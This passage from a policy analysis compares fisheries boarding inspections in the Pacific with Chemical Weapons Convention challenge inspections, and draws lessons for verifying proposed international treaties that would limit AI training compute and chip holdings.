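SPRFMO's compliance review for the year that began that October is somewhat better evidence. SPRFMO's *13th Annual Meeting Report* (2025) says the compliance committee considered 31 possible problems and settled all but one, which concerned the authorisation of an EU vessel. If any vessel did refuse boarding off Peru, members dealt with the case without the deadlock that followed the 2022 refusals.

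There seems to be no public record of a vessel refusing boarding in the South Pacific from 2024 to 2026. This is weak evidence that crews would now cooperate, because the South Pacific Regional Fisheries Management Organisation (SPRFMO) recorded no boardings between October 2024 and September 2025.

### How common is refusal?

The only usable count of refused boardings comes from the North Pacific Fisheries Commission (NPFC), which lists 13 refusals since 2018 alongside 228 inspections. It is unclear whether the 228 include the refused boardings, but the refusal rate is between 5% and 6% either way.

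None of the 13 refusals occurred in 2025, although inspections reached a record 66 that year. If the refusals had fallen at random among all 228 inspections, the chance of none falling in 2025 would be about 1%. Refusals probably became rarer, but the evidence is weaker than the 1% figure suggests. Refusals may come in clusters, as they did around the *James*, which would make a year without refusals less surprising. The United States, which had made more North Pacific inspections than any other country, also made no inspections there in 2025. If crews were more likely to refuse American officers, their absence would explain part of the change.

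The count may also miss some resistance. A vessel that sails off before the patrol ship can hail it may never be recorded as a refusal. Inspecting governments announced two further boardings in 2025 and then cancelled them, for reasons the NPFC doesn't give. Officers also reported one case of obstruction that year, after they had boarded.

The NPFC's overview doesn't give the flags of the 13 vessels that refused. Chinese vessels accounted for 157 of the 228 inspections, so if every fleet refused at the same rate, about nine of the refusals would be theirs. The actual number could be anywhere from 0 to 13.

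The overview also does not show whether any flag state suspended a licence or ordered a vessel to port. According to NPFC's *9th Meeting of the Technical and Compliance Committee Report* (2026), a working group made no further progress on the wider question of what a flag state must do once it is established that its vessel committed a serious violation, a category that includes refusal. The group did write a voluntary guide for inspectors.

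There seems to be no published count of refusals for the western Pacific. The WCPFC could now compile one, because its online system has let inspecting states record refusals since March 2025.

### Rivalry or routine?

Some Americans openly treat fisheries patrols as part of the competition with China. Goodno, a US Marine Corps colonel, argues that leading the fight against illegal fishing off South America would help the United States counter China's growing influence there. He suggests using Coast Guard cutters that now deploy to the Middle East for this. Proposals like this make it easier for China to portray inspections as political. The *James*'s patrol also took place while China was firing missiles into the sea off Taiwan, and China raised both disputes with the American ambassador at the same meeting.

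But Goodno also wants the United States to treat all fleets alike and to work with China on rules both can accept. He concedes that past American enforcement has been inconsistent. A government's strategic motives don't make a boarding unlawful, as long as the officers follow the procedures and don't harass the vessel.

The number of Chinese vessels boarded in the South Pacific provides almost no evidence about bias. Mongabay reports that 528 of the 531 squid vessels there in 2024 flew China's flag, so even a patrol that chose squid vessels at random would board almost only Chinese ones. The decision to send a cutter to that fishery is more informative, but American patrols in both the North and the South Pacific have been too irregular to look like a sustained campaign.

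Rival states have continued to board one another's fishing vessels, and inspectors in the North Pacific recorded no refusals in 2025. That year, Canadian officers inspected 22 Chinese vessels and one Russian vessel, and Japanese officers inspected ten Chinese vessels. Russian officers inspected 11 Chinese vessels and one Japanese vessel, and Chinese officers inspected one Japanese and two South Korean vessels. These inspections took place even though Japan and Canada have sanctioned Russia over its invasion of Ukraine and both have serious disputes with China.

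Chinese crews have often let American officers board too. The NPFC doesn't publish a full count of American inspections of Chinese vessels, but its yearly totals set a minimum. In 2019, for example, 26 of the 36 inspections were of Chinese vessels, and countries other than the United States made only three inspections, so American officers must have made at least 23 of the 26. The same reasoning for every year since 2018 gives at least 44 American inspections of Chinese vessels. Even if all 13 refusals were by Chinese vessels turning Americans away, and the NPFC counted each one as an inspection, at least 31 inspections went ahead.

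Officials from these countries still work together on the practical side of boarding. WCPFC's *DRAFT Chair’s Summary Report* (2026) lists China, the United States, Japan, Canada and Taiwan among the participants in an April 2026 online meeting of its boarding working group.

Letting inspectors aboard is only part of cooperation. Russia accepted a Canadian boarding in 2025 but did not answer Canada's first report. Chinese and Russian officers reported no violations on any vessel they inspected that year. Governments may find it easy to accept inspections that lead to few penalties.

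On balance, the evidence suggests that boarding is routine even between rivals, at least in the North Pacific. This is less clear in the South Pacific. SPRFMO has not made public any consequences for the two vessels that China ordered to refuse boarding in 2022, and no American patrol seems to have boarded squid vessels there since 2023. It is therefore hard to predict whether China, which has since agreed to detailed boarding rules, would give the same order during another crisis over Taiwan.

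## How do fishing boardings compare with the challenge inspections proposed for AI treaties?

Fishing boardings are routine checks that require no suspicion, and rival states board each other's vessels every year. A challenge inspection is a short-notice search that one state demands because it suspects another of cheating. The challenge inspections proposed for AI treaties are modelled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but as of July 2025 no member had ever requested one. The fishing record is therefore better evidence about regular checks of known data centres than about searches for secret ones. It suggests that rivals can get used to inspecting each other when little is at stake, but AI sites hold more valuable secrets than fishing vessels and are much easier to hide.

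### How a challenge inspection works

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans making, keeping and using chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely inspects the plants and stockpiles that members declare. A government could cheat by leaving a plant off its declaration, so the negotiators added challenge inspections to cover undeclared sites. The United States had proposed inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, but the final text gives the inspected state more protection.

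*Article IX* of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection of any place on another member's territory or under its control. Members should first try to settle their doubts by asking the other state, which must answer within ten days, but they can skip this step. The demand must describe the site and the suspected breach, and include the information behind the suspicion.

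A demand for a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention goes to the OPCW's director-general and its 41-member Executive Council. The council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of all its members, or 31, vote within 12 hours that the demand is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The accuser and the accused can't vote, so if both sit on the council, the inspection goes ahead if at least nine of the other 39 members don't vote to stop it. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, reports that participants in a workshop of 28 experts thought a successful block extremely unlikely.

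The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, part of the treaty's verification annex, sets the timetable. Suppose Kestria accuses Arvania of making nerve gas at an undeclared factory. The OPCW must tell Arvania which site will be inspected at least 12 hours before the inspectors land. If it gives notice at the start of Monday, they can land at noon that day. Arvania may dispute the boundary of the area that Kestria wants searched, but it must bring the inspectors to the edge of the site within 36 hours of landing, by the end of Tuesday. The dispute can then last another 72 hours, so Arvania must let the inspectors in within 108 hours of landing, by the end of Friday. They then have 84 hours to search.

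Arvania could therefore have five full days between learning the location and letting inspectors in. At some declared sites, including chemical weapons stores, inspectors wait no more than about 27 hours after landing.

While the inspectors wait outside, they may film the exits, take air and soil samples, and check goods vehicles that leave. They are not allowed to search people or private cars. The experts at the 2002 workshop noted that staff could drive incriminating documents out past the inspectors.

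None of the inspectors may be a national of Kestria or Arvania. Kestria may send an observer. Arvania can turn the observer away, but the inspectors must then record the refusal in their report.

Inside the site, the two sides negotiate what the inspectors will see, a system called managed access. Arvania may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or limit the inspectors to some of the buildings, which they choose, but it may not do any of this to hide a violation. If it keeps an object covered, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that the object is unrelated to the accusation, such as by lifting part of the cover or letting an inspector look in from a doorway. British officials who ran trial inspections at their own government's sites concluded that no building is too secret for some form of access.

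The Executive Council then considers whether Arvania broke the convention and whether Kestria abused its right to request an inspection. The council can consider making Kestria pay some of the cost if it abused that right. If Arvania broke the convention, the members can suspend its rights under the convention, recommend joint measures against it or take the case to the United Nations.

The nuclear test ban treaty of 1996 has a similar procedure. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) notes that one member's request could lead to an inspection covering up to 1,000 square kilometres. At least 30 of the 51 members of the test ban's council would have to approve each inspection, whereas an inspection under the chemical weapons treaty goes ahead unless that treaty's council stops it. The test ban treaty has never entered into force, so its inspection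 rules are also untested.

### Why no state has asked for one

OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms that no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 28 years, and there seems to have been no request since. In OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025), its head told members that staff cannot start an investigation on their own, even though allegations of chemical weapons use had been growing.

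By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention, and Cuba had accused the United States of violating it at Guantanamo Bay, but neither accuser demanded an inspection.

Tucker gives several reasons for this restraint. The accused state might retaliate by demanding an inspection of the accuser. The accuser might also expose how it learned of the suspected site, because what governments hear in the Executive Council tends to leak. Inspectors need precise information to know where to look, while the accuser wants to disclose as little as possible. And since the convention sets no standard of proof, the decision to accuse another state is mostly political.

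Each year without a challenge inspection also makes the first one look like a graver step, which discourages states from requesting it. Participants in the workshop thought that one or two inspections a year would be healthy, but they expected many members to oppose lowering the threshold for requesting one. That threshold has probably risen since then, because another two decades have passed without a request.

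American officials gave a more practical reason. John Bolton, then under secretary of state for arms control, blamed poor management at the OPCW and said it would be risky to burden the organisation before it had solved its problems, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. May Request Chemical Weapons Convention Inspections*. That reason can't explain the decades that followed, under different OPCW managers and American governments.

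States have also found substitutes for challenge inspections. The OPCW has sent special missions to Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom at members' request. Britain, for example, invited the OPCW after the Salisbury poisoning of 2018. An invited team doesn't have to deal with a hostile host, and nobody has to accuse the country it visits.

States sometimes act on a suspected violation without requesting an inspection. On 14 April 2018, a week after a chemical attack in Douma, Syria, an American-led coalition bombed sites that it linked to Syria's chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have demanded an inspection instead. An inspection would have put evidence before the convention's other members, but the request would also have warned Syria which site was under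 suspicion. A government that trusts its own intelligence may see little to gain from requesting an inspection.

The unused right to demand a search could still deter cheating, because a government that builds a secret plant can't be sure that no one will demand one. But nobody can measure this effect, and it must weaken as governments come to believe that the right will never be used. The Fish Stocks Agreement has the same problem with its strongest power, taking a vessel to port when the flag state fails to act, which inspectors also seem never to have used. Ordinary inspections continue under both systems, and the OPCW had made almost 3,000 by mid-2007.

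### What the AI proposals would inspect

Companies train advanced AI systems by running enormous numbers of calculations on specialised chips, usually thousands in one data centre. Proposed treaties would therefore limit the number of calculations, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), and track the chips.

Wasil and colleagues made an early survey of ways to verify such limits. States could use some of them without the suspect's help, such as satellite images, electricity data and customs records. Others depend on special features built into chips. The remaining methods are inspections at three kinds of site:

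- **Data centres:** inspectors would match the chips' identifiers against a declared inventory, read their activity logs, examine records of large training runs and look for tampering.
- **Chip factories:** inspectors would estimate output from the number of chip-making machines, and take samples during production to check that chips have any features the treaty requires.
- **AI developers:** inspectors would review code, interview staff and check that the company tests its systems for dangers as promised.

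The inspectors could work for a national government or an international body. They might visit on a schedule, stay at a site permanently or come at short notice because of a suspected violation. The survey also lists ways to cheat, including hiding hardware, falsifying logs and moving the work to an organisation that has not registered as an AI developer.

For the short-notice visits, the survey cites challenge inspections "similar to those conducted by" the OPCW. The OPCW has never conducted a challenge inspection, so the precedent consists of rules and practice exercises.

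The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that warns of extinction from AI, has a more ambitious plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans at all mental tasks until it can be built safely, which could take decades.

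The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025), or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored chips. A technical body would coordinate the checks, but the United States and China could also verify each other's compliance independently.

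Challenge inspections have a smaller role in this plan. The coalition would use them, along with supply-chain records, electricity data, spying and whistleblowers, to find chips that owners had failed to declare. The plan also bans some AI research, and governments would enforce that ban mostly through intelligence, interviews with researchers and reports from insiders.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there was no political will for their proposed agreement when they wrote, and they suggest building up to it in stages. Neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to halt AI development.

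The survey by Wasil and colleagues draws its precedents from nuclear and chemical arms control, financial regulation and the tracking of medicines, but not from fisheries. Lessons from fishing boardings are therefore inferred by comparing the two sets of rules, and nobody has tested them on an AI treaty.

### The systems side by side

| | Fishing boardings | Chemical challenge inspections | AI proposals |
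|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | None needed | One member's accusation | None at monitored sites; suspicion for hidden ones |
| **Inspectors** | Officers of another member state | OPCW staff from neither state involved | National or international inspectors, or both |
| **Place** | A vessel outside any state's territory | Any site under a member's control | Data centres, chip factories and developers' premises |
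| **Warning** | A radio call | At least 12 hours, and up to five days before entry | Short notice for challenge inspections |
| **Time on site** | Usually up to four hours | Up to 84 hours | Continuous at monitored sites, at least at first |
| **Protection of secrets** | Little needed | Managed access | Limited access, or devices that reveal only what inspectors need |
| **Response to a refusal or violation** | The flag state acts against the vessel | Members act together against the state | Coalition members use diplomacy, sanctions or stronger measures |
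| **Use so far** | Roughly 300 a year in the WCPFC, the NPFC and NAFO combined | None as of July 2025 | None |

Fishing boardings most resemble the regular checks of monitored data centres. In both cases, inspectors start without an accusation and compare a declaration, such as a vessel's logbook or a data centre's inventory of chips, with what is on site.

### Finding something to inspect

Aircraft can spot a fishing vessel that has switched off its tracker, but a hidden data centre may look like any other warehouse. About 130 chips could reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days if each performed about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, roughly half the top speed of an H100 in low-precision arithmetic. They would fit in 17 servers and use perhaps 200 kilowatts with cooling, which is not unusual for a commercial building, so satellites and electricity data would probably miss them.

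However, the draft sets that limit cautiously low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese system released in 2025, took about four times as many operations as the limit allows, and leading developers use thousands of chips. A secret project on that scale would be much easier to notice. Chip purchases could also reveal it, because few companies can make advanced chips.

The bigger difficulty is that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability keeps falling. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut it to a third each year. At that rate, work that takes 2,700 chips today would take 100 in three years. This is why they want to restrict research as well as chips. Fisheries inspectors don't have this problem, because the vessels they look for stay about the same size.

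A patrol that boards 4% of a fleet gives every crew some reason to follow the rules, as long as it varies which vessels it boards. Random checks don't work for secret data centres, because inspectors have no list to choose from. They need a tip, and whoever supplies it has to worry about exposing intelligence sources, a concern that has also discouraged accusations over chemical weapons.

### What inspectors could learn on site

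Inspectors at a declared data centre could count the chips, much as officers aboard the *Corvina* can estimate the fish in the hold. Chips are better evidence than fish in one respect, because if each has its own identifier, inspectors could compare the inventory with the manufacturer's sales records and ask where any missing chips went.

The chips' past use is harder to establish. Suppose an Arvanian data centre has 1,000 chips, all present, and its log records that they spent the last 30 days answering customers' questions. In that time they could have performed about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, more than twice the draft's limit. If the operator falsified the log, a banned training run could have taken place, and counting the chips would not reveal it. Fishing inspectors face the same problem when a crew moves fish to a carrier vessel and omits the transfer from the logbook.

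The proposed solution is a chip that keeps a record its owner can't alter, much like a logbook that automatically records fish as they come aboard. But the coalition would have to develop reliable versions, and old chips would lack this feature. Until then, the draft relies on people with continuous access. No fisheries body could afford to provide that through its patrol ships, so observers who live aboard fishing vessels are a closer equivalent.

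Five days' warning would also weaken an inspection of a data centre more than one of a chemical plant. Nerve gas production can leave traces in pipes and soil, and inspectors carry equipment to detect them. But a data centre's operator can stop a training run in seconds and delete the logs. A trained system with a trillion parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, takes up about a terabyte if each parameter needs one byte. Someone could copy it to a pocket-sized drive and take it away in a private car, which chemical inspectors are not allowed to search.

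The chips themselves are harder to move, but it can be done. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's timetable, inspectors might not reach the perimeter until 48 hours after the host learns which site they want to see. The host must record its own traffic for part of that time, but Tucker reports that the OPCW considered these records worthless as evidence. The accusing state could watch by satellite for departing trucks, but an AI treaty would still need a much shorter delay. Fishing crews usually get only a radio call, and even that can give them time to throw things overboard.

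### Secrets

A fishing company may want to hide its best fishing grounds from competitors, but its vessel rarely contains anything that matters to national security. A data centre, by contrast, may hold a company's most valuable software, its customers' data and military work. Scher and colleagues list the risk that verification could leak sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan.

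Such fears can keep a state out of a treaty. Israel signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993 but has not ratified it. One of its concerns was that a challenge inspection at its Dimona nuclear site could reveal secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

Managed access works less well for AI than for chemicals. Under managed access, the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host log off and cover its computers. Inspectors at a chemical plant can still examine tanks and ask for samples, but inspectors at a data centre need to inspect the computers themselves. An AI treaty would have to give inspectors some view of what the computers are doing.

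One possible compromise, which chemical inspectors already use, is analysis software that can hide most of the results and show only whether a sample contains chemicals of interest. A similar device in a data centre might show whether a training run had exceeded the limit without revealing what the company was training. Wasil and colleagues suggest limited access of this kind. But such tools detect only what they were designed to detect, so chemical software may miss a new poison and its AI counterpart might miss a new training method. The 2002 workshop found that hiding results seriously reduced the value of sampling.

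An AI inspectorate would also depend on experts in computer forensics, whom the OPCW did not recruit in 2002. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for advanced AI research. Many qualified inspectors would presumably have worked for the companies they were inspecting, or for competitors, which would make secrets even harder to protect.

### Territory, refusal and blame

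On the high seas, inspectors bring their own ship and can reach a vessel without its government's help, whereas on land they depend on the host country from the moment they arrive. The OPCW complained in 2025 that 51 of its 193 members had not named an airport or other point of entry for inspectors, and 107 had given no information about radio frequencies. Domestic law can also slow inspectors down. In the United States, officials may need a separate warrant for each owner who refuses access.

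Language is a problem in both settings. At a practice inspection in Brazil, some of the OPCW's inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood only about three quarters of what they heard. The WCPFC's boarding officers have a standard questionnaire in several languages, but it would be hard to write one for a conversation about training code.

A host can obstruct a land inspection without openly refusing it, by disputing the boundary, examining every piece of the team's equipment and covering whatever it likes. A fishing master has fewer ways to delay, so resistance at sea is easier to recognise. When the two Chinese squid vessels fled in 2022, the refusal was clear, even though the governments disagreed about whether the vessels had the right to refuse.

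The most important difference is that a boarding normally puts only a private vessel under suspicion, while a challenge inspection accuses a government of violating the treaty. If officers boarding a vessel find a false logbook, the flag state can fine the owner, report that it has done its duty and keep its reputation. China and Russia both did this in 2025. A government that is itself accused can't settle the matter by fining someone else.

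Some AI violations would resemble fishing violations. If a company hid 100 chips from its own government, that government might welcome foreign inspectors, or at least prosecute the company to show good faith. A secret state project would be different, because the violator would control the police, the courts and access to the site. The nearest fishing parallel is the 2022 refusal, which China said it had ordered. The regional body took no public action against the two vessels, and an accusation of secret AI work would be far more serious.

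Voting rules would also affect whether inspections go ahead. In the 2025 draft, the United States and China are the first members of the Executive Council. The Chemical Weapons Convention bars the accuser and the accused from voting on whether to stop an inspection. With only two members, that rule would leave nobody to vote when one accused the other, so the treaty would have to make inspections automatic or let the accused block them. In 2023, China was able to use such a veto to keep its own vessels off SPRFMO's blacklist.

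### Can rivals treat AI inspections as routine?

An optimist could argue that boardings have already made intrusive inspection routine between rivals, at least in the North Pacific. If states with such bad relations can let one another's armed services board their fishing vessels, perhaps they could also let one another's engineers into their data centres.

Under the fishing schemes, the inspecting state chooses the vessel and doesn't have to justify its choice with evidence. This removes two of the obstacles that have discouraged chemical challenge inspections: the inspecting state doesn't have to accuse another government or reveal how it knows about a suspected violation. Frequent boardings also make each one more routine. The experts at the 2002 workshop wanted challenge inspections to become routine too, but could not see how to achieve this.

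But fishing is an easy case, because a government that lets a rival inspect a squid vessel risks a fine for the owner and some embarrassment. New START, the nuclear arms treaty that Wasil and colleagues cite, is a closer comparison. It allowed the United States and Russia 18 inspections a year each, and these went smoothly for years even though they involved real military secrets. They stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and had not resumed when Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine. Yet Russia still accepted a Canadian fisheries inspection in 2025. Routine inspections seem to survive a political crisis more easily when they cover fishing vessels rather than missiles.

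Members of the chemical convention were also slow to let each other choose targets for regular inspections. The convention allows them to propose certain chemical plants for inspection, but ten years after it took effect they had not agreed on how to do this. The OPCW instead picked these plants by a weighted random draw. It planned 118 such inspections in 2007, when members had declared 4,767 plants, so about 2.5% could expect a visit. This is slightly less than the share of vessels that inspectors checked in the western Pacific in 2024.

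An AI treaty could combine the two approaches by letting each state make a fixed number of short-notice visits a year without stating a reason. New START had such a quota for known military sites. Extending it to suspected secret sites would let a state act on a tip without publishing it, and would make a visit less insulting. The host would worry that its rival was using the quota to steal technology, a problem no fisheries body has had to solve, so the visits would probably have to be few and the inspectors' equipment tightly restricted.

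The choice of inspectors would also affect whether anyone believed the results. Fisheries officers from different countries, even close allies, report violations at very different rates. If American and Chinese teams inspected each other's data centres, each government might dismiss the other's findings as biased. The OPCW avoids this by excluding nationals of the two states involved, but it then has to rely on inspectors whom both governments may consider less skilled than their own. Mixed teams are a possible compromise, and Canada and Japan already exchange officers on their fisheries patrols.

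### Is inspection worth having without the power to punish?

The sceptical argument is that if states can't punish one another's fishing crews, they seem unlikely to punish a great power for a secret AI project. After a boarding, inspectors write a report, the flag state investigates its own vessel, and the public rarely learns the penalty. Boardings in the western Pacific are also so rare that an ordinary fine would probably not deter profitable cheating.

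In fisheries, inspection reports can help other states put pressure on a flag state. Russia responded to Canada's findings about a Russian vessel only after Canada had nominated the vessel for the blacklist, which Canada could not have done without its inspectors' evidence. Prompt reports also help flag states finish their investigations.

Inspection reports may matter even more in arms control than in fishing, because the states that read them can protect themselves. A country that learns of overfishing can do little about the fish already taken. If the United States or China learned that the other was secretly training a banned system, it could impose sanctions, leave the agreement or restart its own programme. Scher and colleagues propose starting with diplomacy and sanctions, and allow for stronger action to disrupt a dangerous project. Inspectors under an AI treaty would therefore not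 need the power to impose fines, as long as governments believed their reports.

That last condition is hard to meet because, when a response could be as drastic as ending the treaty, the accused state has a strong reason to dispute the evidence and its rivals may hesitate to act on anything ambiguous. States also need milder options for lesser breaches. Wasil and colleagues point out that small-scale chip smuggling should bring a weaker response than an illegal training run. Fisheries bodies have a useful range of responses, from warnings and fines to suspended licences and blacklisting, although they often apply them slowly.

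Speed matters more in enforcing an AI treaty than in enforcing fishing rules. A fisheries violation usually does limited damage, and a fine two years later can still discourage the next one, whereas the 2025 draft is meant to prevent an event that could not be undone. Under the WCPFC's rules, a flag state has two months just to report on its progress, by which time a 90-day training run would be two thirds finished. The timetable for chemical weapons inspections is faster. Even with every permitted delay, the search would end eight and a half days after the host received notice, and the inspectors would have to submit a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to their office.

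Inspectors with continuous access to a monitored data centre might not have to wait for a report. If the treaty let them have the chips switched off while governments argued over what had happened, they could stop a violation without punishing anyone. Fisheries inspectors can't act as quickly, because unless the flag state agrees to more, they must normally leave a vessel at sea, with its nets and hooks still aboard, and hope that its government orders it into port.
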